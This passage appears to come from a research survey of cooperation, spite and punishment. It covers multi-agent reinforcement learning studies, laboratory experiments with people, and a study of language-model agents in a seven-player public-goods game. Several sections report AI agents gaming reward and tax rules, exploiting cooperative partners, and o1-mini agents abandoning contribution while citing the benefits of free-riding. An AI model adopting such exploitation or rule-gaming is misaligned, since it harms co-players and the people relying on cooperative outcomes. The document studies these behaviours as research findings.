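Even agents with identical abilities can have different aims. This was a problem for Hughes's guilty agents, which needed nearly everyone in the group to share their guilt. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) paired selfish learners and five kinds of moral learner in every combination, for 10,000 rounds of three games. Each agent saw what both players had done in the previous round.

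In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The moral agents learn only from the rewards below, which replace their own payoffs. Comparing the rewards within a single round shows which agents can be exploited.

| Agent | Reward | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
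| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Cooperates (6 against 5) | Cooperates (5 against 4) |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperates (0 against −5) | Indifferent (0 either way) |
| Equality | 1 minus the payoff gap divided by the sum | Cooperates (1 against 0.4) | Defects (1 against 0.4) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Cooperates (5 against 0) | Cooperates (5 against 0) |
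| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Cooperates (1 against 0.2) | Cooperates (0.7 against 0.5) |

A selfish partner does best by defecting against the utilitarian, kind and mixed agents. It then gets 4 and they each get 1. A fairness term is not always enough to prevent this. The mixed agent defects against defectors only if equality makes up more than 62.5 per cent of its reward.

The equality agent is safe here, but it values mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation. It also becomes spiteful in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator paired with a defector gets 2 while the defector gets 5. Against a defector, the equality agent defects too, giving up one unit to take four from its partner. Over many rounds, this could teach the partner to cooperate, but the agent prefers to do it even in the last round, when it can't affect later play.

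### A selfish newcomer in a mixed population

A group's concern for others also affects what newcomers learn. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained populations whose members had different SVO angles, stopped their learning, and then trained a selfish newcomer against them. Their SVO reward is linear, unlike the target-share formula used by McKee and colleagues:

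Uᵢ = xᵢ · cos θ + m · sin θ

where m is again the others' average payoff. The angles in the two-player games were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Relative to its own payoff, an agent at 60° gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1.7, and an agent at 75° gives it 3.7.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in this study uses the payoffs from the earlier example (5, 3, 1 and 0). With these payoffs, an agent cooperates with everyone once that weight exceeds 2/3. Consistent with this calculation, the trained agents learned either to cooperate or to defect, whatever their partner did. The selfish newcomer learned to defect against all of them.

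In other games, newcomers to the same kind of population learned to respond to their partners. In a Stag Hunt, the newcomer tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, which is the best response in that game. This still exploits the cooperators, but it avoids the worst outcome, in which both players defect.

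Madhushani and colleagues then tested the newcomers with unfamiliar partners, including some that played tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, newcomers trained among agents with mixed SVO angles scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those trained among selfish agents scored 0.78. The researchers could not explain the difference, since both kinds of newcomer always defected. Neither kind had met partners that made cooperation worthwhile, and a selfish learner whose partners are kind unconditionally has no reason to discover that cooperating can benefit it.

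The populations also included agents that learned to harm others. In a five-player game about mushrooms, eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's own reward by 0.1 and has a 25 per cent chance of destroying each red mushroom on the map. Agents with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms, which benefit only the eater, and even orange ones. For an agent at −15°, eating an orange mushroom is immediately worthwhile if the other four players lose a total of more than about 1.5 in reward. This calculation ignores the 15 steps the eater spends digesting and any red mushrooms it would otherwise have eaten.

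### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can reward a co-player for cooperating instead of caring about the co-player's payoff. In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) studied Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which agents learn how much of their own reward to send to others. He counts an agent as exploited if its payoff plus the rewards it receives from others is less than it would have earned as an independent selfish learner.

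He tested this in a two-player Escape Room, where one agent pulling the lever is enough to let the other leave, and the agent that pulls it gets a reward of -1. He reduced the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stay where they are and get 0. With LIO, one agent first rewarded the other for pulling the lever and later stopped rewarding it. The other went on pulling the lever at a loss while its partner kept the whole reward for leaving.

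A sender has an incentive to reduce its payments as long as the recipient's behaviour stays the same. The recipient could in principle stop working, but its policy had already settled. A learned habit of cooperation resembles a fixed positive weight in that neither depends on what the co-player does now.

Chelărescu next gave agents an action that rejects incoming payments. This ended both exploitation and cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start with 0. The game leaves little room for agreement, because the worker loses if the payment is below 1 and the sender loses if it is above 1.1. The same defence might do less damage in a game with a larger surplus to share.

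In Cleanup, one agent cleaned and ended with a return of about +100, while the agent that collected apples and paid it ended with −60. Independent learners got about +5 each. Rejecting payments cannot help an agent that pays too much, and whenever the apple collector tried to pay less, its partner stopped cleaning.

### Gifts that depend on surprise

LASE is the method by Kong and colleagues described earlier, in which an agent gives more of its reward to co-players that behave better than it predicted. After each action, the agent works out its gift to each co-player as follows:

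1. A network estimates the agent's future payoff, Q, from what it observes and what everyone has just done.
2. Another network predicts how likely the co-player was to take each possible action, using a guess at what the co-player could see.
3. The agent averages Q over those actions, weighted by their predicted probabilities, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
4. It compares the actual Q with this average.

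The share of its reward that it gives is

(actual Q − expected Q) / [(N − 1) · (best Q − worst Q)]

where "best" and "worst" refer to the actions the co-player could have taken. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. Gifts move reward between agents without changing the total.

As before, a co-player that cooperates receives a share of 1 − p, where p is the agent's predicted probability that it would cooperate. The largest shares therefore go to co-players that cooperate when the agent least expected them to.

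This also limits how reliably two LASE agents can cooperate. Kong and colleagues trained a pair in a game that pays each agent 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. The pair learned to cooperate about 93 per cent of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. In the researchers' simplified model of learning, cooperation settles at 83 per cent with these payoffs, because above that rate the gifts are too small to outweigh the gain from defecting.

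If a LASE agent meets a selfish partner that gives nothing back, and correctly predicts how often the partner cooperates, its own reward favours defecting while using gifts to get the partner to cooperate. Both agents' average rewards per round, after gifts, depend on the partner's cooperation rate.

| Partner's cooperation rate | Partner's average | LASE agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
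| 42% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 83% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 1.20 |

A partner that treats the current size of the gift as fixed increases its cooperation to 83 per cent, where cooperating no longer benefits it. A partner that understands how its reputation affects the gift stops at 42 per cent. This second partner gains 0.21 per round, while the LASE agent loses 0.63. As in the Samaritan's dilemma, the recipient benefits from being less helpful than it could be. In the last row, the LASE agent instead exploits a completely reliable partner.

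Kong and colleagues tested LASE with several kinds of partner in a four-agent version of Cleanup without beams. When its three partners followed fixed rules, LASE gave the most to the one that always cleaned, less to the one that moved at random, and the least to the one that only collected apples. The formula would give the reliable cleaner nothing if LASE could predict every move, so its predictions were probably imperfect. These errors seem to have made the gifts fairer in this test.

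In another experiment, one LASE agent trained alongside three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of the learners to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two learners collected apples. When an agent that maximised the group's total reward took the LASE agent's place, the group did about equally well, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. This is good evidence that LASE protects an agent from ordinary selfish learners.

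The experiments did not test this weakness, because none of these partners tried to lower the LASE agent's expectations and then exceed them. The fixed partners could not change their behaviour, and the selfish learners were not designed to plan around the agent's predictions.

For comparison, Kong and colleagues built a variant that would remove the weakness. It assumes that every action is equally likely instead of using the predictions, so a bad reputation no longer increases the gift. The variant performed only somewhat worse overall, but in Cleanup its gifts were about a third larger and its equality score fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

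### Shifting income to pay less tax

The closest case of learners gaming a redistribution rule comes from the AI Economist, a set of simulations in which agents earn income and pay tax on it. The agents learned to shift the timing of their income to lower their tax.

The timing of an agent's earnings can change how much tax it pays. Suppose the tax rate in each period is 50 per cent on the first 10 units and 10 per cent on anything above. An agent that earns 10 in each of two periods pays 10 in tax. If it earns nothing in the first period and 20 in the second, it pays 6. If rates rose with income instead, the agent would save tax by spreading its earnings evenly.

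If an agent's co-players compare running totals, it could time its payoffs for similar reasons. Learning to game a tax is easier, though, because an agent that shifts its income receives the saving directly. Under an inequity-averse reward, the agent benefits only if the others respond to its apparent poverty by helping it or leaving it alone. Averaging over a longer period would make brief shifts less useful. In Mohamed and colleagues' ledger, for example, a single episode has little effect on the average.

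### Reciprocity as a defence

Weights that change with a co-player's behaviour can also make exploitation harder. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account with each co-player. An action's influence is the difference between the other agent's expected return after that action and its expected return after the actor's usual behaviour. The account, B, changes at each step by

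co-player's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the co-player

and the Reciprocator receives an extra reward of

B × its own influence on the co-player.

B therefore acts as the Reciprocator's effective weight on that co-player, positive after the co-player has helped and negative after it has done harm. Unlike an envious agent, a Reciprocator gains from harming a co-player only when B is negative. Punishment moves a negative B back towards zero, so the incentive to punish fades.

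Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives about −1 and mutual defection about −2. They also tested Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), a method that trains an agent in advance to steer how its opponents learn.

| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
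| MFOS and selfish learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

MFOS earned far more than its partner against a selfish learner, but only slightly more against a Reciprocator. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to collect mostly its own coins, and both agents earned positive returns.

Like LASE, a Reciprocator measures a co-player's help against a baseline of what it normally expects. If this baseline closely followed recent behaviour, a co-player could quickly change what counts as help. Zhou and colleagues therefore update it only periodically, using many past episodes. This slows manipulation, but a patient co-player might still shift the baseline.

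When the agents learned from sampled games, the baseline also caused them to cycle in and out of cooperation instead of settling down. Once a selfish partner cooperated reliably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour. The Reciprocator's ordinary payoffs then dominated its reward, and it began to exploit the partner. The partner defected more, the account began to affect the Reciprocator's reward again, and cooperation returned.

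Reciprocators also need a lot of information. In these experiments they saw the full state of the game and everyone's actions and payoffs. Zhou and colleagues did not test them in larger groups, where it is harder to work out who helped whom.

### Switching between fairness and efficiency

Selfish agents gain an advantage by exploiting altruists, so a population in which successful learners spread might become entirely selfish. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found a simple learning rule that does better than selfishness in many two-player games. A player following this rule repeatedly considers small random changes to its strategy. It accepts some changes only if they raise the sum of both payoffs, and others only if they narrow the gap between them. The larger the current gap, the more often it uses the second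 test.

In a repeated game where a player can pay 1 to give its partner 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs and usually ended up defecting. When one player used the switching rule, most pairs cooperated, even though the other player was still selfish.

The switching player can lead a pair out of mutual defection. Payoffs are equal under mutual defection, so the player mostly tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If its partner exploits this, the payoff gap widens and the player switches to pursuing fairness. Its cooperation therefore comes to depend on what the partner does. Once cooperating benefits the selfish partner more than defecting, the partner learns to cooperate too.

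Both tests are necessary. A player whose reward depended only on the total payoff learned to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected, as the calculation for a fixed positive weight predicts. A player whose reward depended only on the gap between payoffs achieved equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness did little better than selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves compete, with more successful rules becoming more common. The result depended on how long players had to learn before their success was measured:

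- With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfishness won, because the switching player's early sacrifices had not yet paid off.
- For somewhat longer periods, whichever rule was already common enough won.
- After about 60 steps, the switching rule took over even when it started with one player in a thousand.

Selfish learning can still prevail over long periods in games where two selfish players already reach the highest total but divide it unfairly. Selection acts on average payoffs, so a fairer division brings no advantage in these games. The results also come from pairs, and McAvoy and colleagues note that larger groups have the same difficulty as Fehr and Schmidt's public-goods game, where a player cannot withdraw cooperation from the defector alone.

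Selfish agents can avoid mutual defection if they learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows this for populations of short-sighted learners, each of which learns against the whole population at once, and finds that randomness in learning can have a similar effect. Comparing other-regarding agents with selfish agents that all learn at the same rate may therefore overstate the benefit of concern for others.

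## Experiments with people on spite, punishment and exploitation

Fehr and Schmidt built their formula to summarise how people behave when they play for money in a laboratory. People in such games pay to destroy what others have, and some carry on feuds for many rounds. But they also react to things the formula leaves out, such as who started a fight and whether a rich player deserves the money.

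### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let 116 people in groups of four pay to destroy one another's winnings. Everyone first placed bets over ten rounds. Two players in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, could bet up to 130 units a round instead of 100, and later received a gift of 500. These two entered the last stage with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player then decided once, anonymously, how much of the others' money to "burn". Burning one unit cost the player between 0.02 and 0.25 units, and nobody received the burned money.

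In the experiment, 62.5 per cent of the subjects burned other people's money, although they could gain no money by doing so, and the average subject lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. The share of burners was almost the same after Zizzo and Oswald excluded people who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, so confusion does not explain the burning.

The price mattered less than inequity aversion predicts. By the same reasoning as the spite threshold, a subject who has less than the other three gains reward from burning one richer player's money if α is above 0.06 at the lowest price, but only if α is above 3 at the highest. Fehr and Schmidt assume that about one person in ten has an α that high. In the experiment, people burned less at the highest price (525 units on average, compared with 940 at the lower prices), but the share of people who burned any money did not depend detectably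 on the price.

Most subjects who burned others' money burned at least as much of the richest player's as of the second richest's, and so on down the ranking, which fits a formula that compares individuals. Poorer subjects also burned money from the arbitrary gifts more readily than money from bets, but the formula treats all money alike. Some richer subjects, including one who wrote afterwards "I fried them first", seem to have burned others' money because they expected to lose their own.

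A related experiment in Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* removed the reason for such pre-emptive burning by carrying out only one randomly chosen person's decision. Almost half the subjects still burned others' money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 48.7 per cent, because three people could burn each subject's money in the first experiment.

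### Punishment with and without an answer

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play the public-goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per period, and each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens. In one condition, players then saw the contributions and could assign each other punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10 per cent. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 for ten.

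In groups that changed every period, people contributed 58 per cent of their tokens when they could punish, two to four times as much as when they could not. Without punishment, contributions fell close to zero. People punished free-riders more the further they fell short of the cooperators, so free-riders could avoid punishment by contributing more.

Nobody in this experiment could take revenge on a particular punisher. Players learned only how much punishment they had received in total, and the computer reshuffled the order in which it listed the others. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage in which people who had been punished could see who had done it and punish them back. In groups that changed every period, this nearly eliminated the benefit:

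| Condition | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets can punish back | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Targets cannot punish back | 6.9 | 10.4 |

The second row comes from a single session of twelve people, but it resembles Fehr and Gächter's result. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that targets retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. The retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free-riders, and their groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

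Players could use a second round of punishment to take revenge or to punish those who had failed to punish a free-rider. To separate the two uses, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, varied what players knew before they could punish again. Six groups of four played 20 periods under each condition.

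| What players know before punishing again | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|
| No further round of punishment | 15.5 |
| Who punished others, but not who punished them | 16.2 |
| Who punished them, but not who punished others | 7.2 |
| Everything, with one further round | 10.6 |
| Everything, with four further rounds | 9.9 |

When players could identify only their own punishers, contributions were less than half of what they were with a single round. Contributions were slightly higher when people who failed to punish faced pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

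With five rounds of punishment in every period, players destroyed on average 41 per cent of one another's initial earnings, not counting what the punishers paid to punish. Average earnings stayed below 20 tokens throughout, so the groups would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment rose in the fifth round, when players could no longer retaliate.

Some exchanges looked much like the mutual fining cycle calculated earlier. In one group, player A contributed 12 tokens and player D nothing. A gave D five punishment points, D gave one back, A gave three more, D gave two, and A gave another two. The players' choice of targets suggests revenge rather than envy. Even players who did not know who had punished them seemed to guess, since they targeted whoever had punished others most.

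### Why longer games can reverse the result

Punishing someone costs money immediately, but the cooperation it produces brings in money over time. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) therefore compared 10-round and 50-round games, with 207 people playing in fixed groups of three. Each token invested paid every player half a token, and a player could give up one token to take three from someone else (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*).

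In the 10-round games, people who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than those who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the 50-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. In a group of three, each player earns half a token more for every extra token that everyone contributes. Punishment must therefore have cost each player about 6.5 tokens per round in the short games and about 1.8 in the long ones.

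In the first ten rounds, people who knew they would play 50 rounds contributed more and punished less than people who knew they would play only ten.

These players could not retaliate against a particular punisher either. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, combined a long game with the chance of revenge, running 30 periods with ten groups of four in each condition. In one condition, players kept the same identification number throughout, and each round of punishment led to another until everyone stopped punishing or could no longer continue.

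| Condition | Average contribution | Earnings, periods 1–15 | Earnings, periods 16–30 | Punishment points, periods 1–15 | Punishment points, periods 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 | – | – |
| One anonymous round | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Open-ended, punishers known | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Contributions were similar in the two conditions with punishment. Punishment became rare and earnings rose when punishers were anonymous, but punishment continued when players could retaliate, and earnings in the second half were then not significantly higher than with no punishment.

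A long horizon therefore helps if the threat of punishment eventually replaces actual punishment, but revenge can prevent this. Most of the continued punishment came from two feuding groups, so open-ended punishment created a small risk of a long feud rather than slightly lowering every group's earnings. The difference in later earnings between the two punishment conditions was not significant.

People also need to see accurately who has contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) studied long games in which players observed contributions imperfectly. Allowing punishment of ordinary strength lowered net earnings, even in the long run. Allowing very severe punishment left net earnings about the same as with no punishment, because its costs offset the gains from cooperation.

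### Punishing the people who contribute most

In some places, people punish those who contribute more than they do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public-goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players stayed in fixed groups of four for ten periods with punishment and ten without. A player could pay one token to remove three from another player, and nobody learned who had punished them.

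| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Players in all 16 cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar degree. Cities differed much more in how often players punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the opportunity to punish did not significantly change contributions.

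Inequity aversion does not explain this behaviour if players compare the current period's earnings. Suppose one player contributes 5 tokens and another contributes 15, so the second earns 10 less. If the first player pays one token to take three from the second, the gap widens by two. Both the payment and the wider gap lower an inequity-averse player's reward. A player who simply liked being ahead would gain from the wider gap, and Herrmann and colleagues mention such competitive motives, along with resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

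According to the study, revenge is the most likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities. Across all cities combined, people who received more punishment in one period did more antisocial punishing in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects.

Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Each city was represented by one group of students, so these correlations cannot establish causation. But they suggest that people bring rules about acceptable behaviour into the laboratory, and that identical payoffs can therefore produce very different outcomes.

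### Evolutionary models of antisocial punishment

In many evolutionary models, punishment could sustain cooperation, but these models assumed that only cooperators punish. Rand and Nowak (2011) dropped this assumption in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*. In their model, individuals contribute, free-ride or stay out of the game for a small fixed income, and more successful strategies spread.

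Without punishment, the three strategies tend to replace one another in a cycle. Free-riders do better than contributors. Once contributors are rare, staying out does better than free-riding, and once most individuals stay out, a few contributors can prosper again. If every type can punish every other type, each can defend itself by punishing whichever one would replace it, so those who stay out benefit from punishing contributors. Rand and Nowak found that selection then favours substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions, and that punishment no longer increases cooperation.

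Retaliation creates a similar obstacle. Janssen and Bushman (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Altruistic Punishment When Retaliation is Possible*, found that altruistic punishment evolves less easily when its targets can strike back. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) describe a more favourable case, in which individuals punish only if enough others are willing to join in. Each punisher loses less when they act together, so punishers can spread even when they start out rare.

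Selection in these models acts on payoffs, so punishment spreads only if it benefits the punisher or those like it. A training reward that puts a negative weight on others' payoffs can reinforce punishment even when it benefits neither.

### Inequality or bad behaviour

Free-riders earn more than contributors, so someone who punishes a free-rider might want to reduce the inequality or to respond to the bad behaviour. Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, separated these motives by removing the behaviour. A computer gave each member of a group of four a random income, and each could then pay 1 to raise or lower another member's income by 3. Of the participants, 68 per cent lowered somebody's income at least once, and 71 per cent of the reductions went to people with above-average incomes, who had done nothing wrong.

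Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) then had the same people play both this random-income game and a public-goods game. Those with a stronger preference for equality were more willing to punish free-riders, so the same disposition may explain both the preference and the punishment.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) kept the size of a theft constant and varied the inequality it produced. In *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, one player could steal 20 cents from another, who could then pay to punish. Depending on the starting amounts, the thief ended up with less than the victim, the same or more. Theft led to more punishment only when it left the thief richer than the victim.

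Punishment cannot reduce inequality between punisher and target if both lose the same amount. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) tested this rule and found that cooperators still punished defectors, and even spent more on it. Defectors, who had punished cooperators when the target lost more than the punisher, stopped doing so when the losses were equal.

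The two groups therefore seem to have had different motives. Cooperators wanted to hurt people who had treated them unfairly, whether or not this changed the gap between them, while defectors wanted to get further ahead. *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality* (Bone and Raihani, 2015) later returned to the stealing game and reached the conclusion in its title. The random-income game is strong evidence that inequality alone motivates many people, but the equal-cost results are equally strong evidence that inequality doesn't fully explain punishment.

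*Experimental Evidence Shows That Negative Motive Attribution Drives Counter-Punishment* (2020) concludes that people retaliate against punishment when they believe the punisher had bad motives. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger drives people both to punish free-riders and to retaliate when punished, and that punishment deters free-riding effectively only if its targets also feel guilt. Guilt made them less eager to retaliate and more cooperative afterwards.

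This guilt differs from the guilt in the inequity-aversion formula, which disappears once a heavy fine leaves a free-rider with less than the others. A person in that position may still feel guilty about having taken advantage of them.

### Choosing among distributions

Punishment experiments mix up views about distribution with anger and revenge. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, left out the provocation. The middle earner in a group of three chose among three distributions, and in most of the games the choice had little or no effect on that person's own payoff. One game offered these options:

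| Option | Richest person | Chooser | Poorest person | Total | Chooser's inequity-averse reward (α = 1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 29 | 3.25 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 4.25 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 5.25 |

Option C scores highest under the formula, although it gives the richest person 6 less than A does, the poorest 4 less, and nobody more. About seven in ten choosers took A, which has the largest total and the highest minimum, and hardly anyone took C. Across all their games, Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total and for the worst-off explained the choices better than inequity aversion did. Fehr and Schmidt's formula did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's rival model, but largely because its predictions often matched those of max-min (maximising the lowest payoff).

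In a 2006 reply, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt pointed out that the subjects had been economics and business students. When they ran one of the games with other people, many more chose equality over a larger total. Bolton and Ockenfels, replying the same year, argued that choices which cost the chooser nothing are weak evidence of how strong a preference is, and found that more people would give up their own money for equality than for efficiency.

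Neither reply makes option C popular. The middle earners had no reason to think that the richest person had behaved badly or received an unfair gift, and the equalising option also hurt the poorest person. Zizzo and Oswald's subjects, by contrast, could single out the rich, and many did. People can evidently give a richer person's payoff negative weight in one situation and positive weight in another with similar payoffs, and no choice of α and β can reproduce this.

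### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In the experiments described so far, people played with other people. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told participants that their partner was either a person or an AI system. Over nine experiments, participants played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, in which one player takes a risk and the other decides whether to reward it. They met each partner anonymously and only once.

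Participants expected the AI system to cooperate about as often as a person would. But when they expected cooperation, or had already received it, they returned it less often to a machine than to a person. The difference therefore came from a willingness to exploit the machine's cooperation, not from distrust, and participants reported less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person.

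A later study by Karpus and colleagues, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), compared participants in the United States and Japan. The Americans again exploited the machine more than they exploited people, but the Japanese participants treated the two about equally, so the effect is not universal.

The American result points to another risk for an agent with a fixed positive weight on its partner, one that experiments among trained agents miss. A person can infer from a description that the agent will keep cooperating, and can then defect in the first round, whereas a selfish learner has to discover this by trial and error. Conditional cooperation helps only if the two meet again or the agent moves second.

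### What differs in trained agents

The effect of allowing retaliation probably carries over to trained agents, because it depends on the structure of the game. Cleanup and Harvest resemble Engelmann and Nikiforakis's open-ended condition, since an agent that has been hit can fire back at any time. But the laboratory games limited the damage. A punisher usually took three tokens from the target for each one spent, while the fining beam takes 50. Fehr and Gächter's players could not lose more than their earnings for the period, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis stopped players from punishing anyone whose earnings were negative. Mohamed's inequity-averse agents had no such limit on their losses in Harvest.

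People also limit how much they harm others. More than a third of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects burned none of the other players' money, even at prices low enough that slight envy would have made burning worthwhile. An agent trained on an envy penalty has no separate reluctance to cause harm.

Norms and foresight reduce the cost of punishment among people before anyone is punished. Players in the 50-round games adjusted in the first rounds because they understood what lay ahead, and students in Boston already had an idea of what a fair contribution was. Agents that learn from scratch have to learn these things by being fined. Reputation has a similar effect among people, because someone known to retaliate only when provoked gives others a reason to behave well. An inequity-averse reward, however, contains no record of who did what.

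For that reason, some remedies that work for people would fail with envious agents. Hiding punishers' identities protects them from revenge, but not from envious agents, which fire at whoever is ahead. In Falk's experiment, when punishers lost as much as the people they punished, spiteful defectors stopped punishing but cooperators continued. Envious agents would stop too, so a designer who wanted to keep the deterrent would have to reward agents separately for punishing defection.

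## What is known about groups of language-model agents

No developer has publicly described training a group of deployed or frontier language-model agents on inequity aversion, a target share of payoffs or a max-min objective. Most training results for these rewards come from small games in which simple networks learn from scratch. Researchers who study language models usually take a finished model, explain a game in a prompt and record its choices. These tests can show how existing models treat one another, but not how training on a non-linear reward would change them.

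### Contributing and punishing in groups of seven

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, with prompts that set no goal. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend tokens from a second allowance of 20. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

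Each agent gets 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and a punishment destroys four tokens. Comparing a group's payoff with 40 plus 0.6 times its average contribution therefore gives an estimate of how much it lost to punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Agents contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round | Estimated loss to punishment |
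|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

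The estimate assumes that agents in the group without sanctions also kept a second allowance. It is close to zero for GPT-4o, as expected, because GPT-4o used almost no punishment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the models preferred rewards to punishment. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model went above 0.88. But punishment can cause large losses even when this ratio is low. Llama-3.3-70B punished much less often than it rewarded, yet it seems to have lost more than a third of its gains from contributing to punishment. The o3-mini agents with high reasoning ended up below the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. This figure and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run.

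Inequity aversion probably doesn't explain most of this punishment. In a group of seven, the formula divides each gap by six. If its guilt coefficient β is 0, an agent that trails only its target and leads the other five would need an envy coefficient α above 3 to gain from punishing. An agent that trails all six others never gains, because paying for the punishment puts it further behind the five bystanders.

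The title refers to the poor results of models that reason at length before answering. Groups of o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing. To justify their choices, agents in such groups cited equilibrium strategies or the benefits of free-riding much more often than agents in cooperative groups did. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison partly reflects differences between developers. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

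### Cooperation under moral framing

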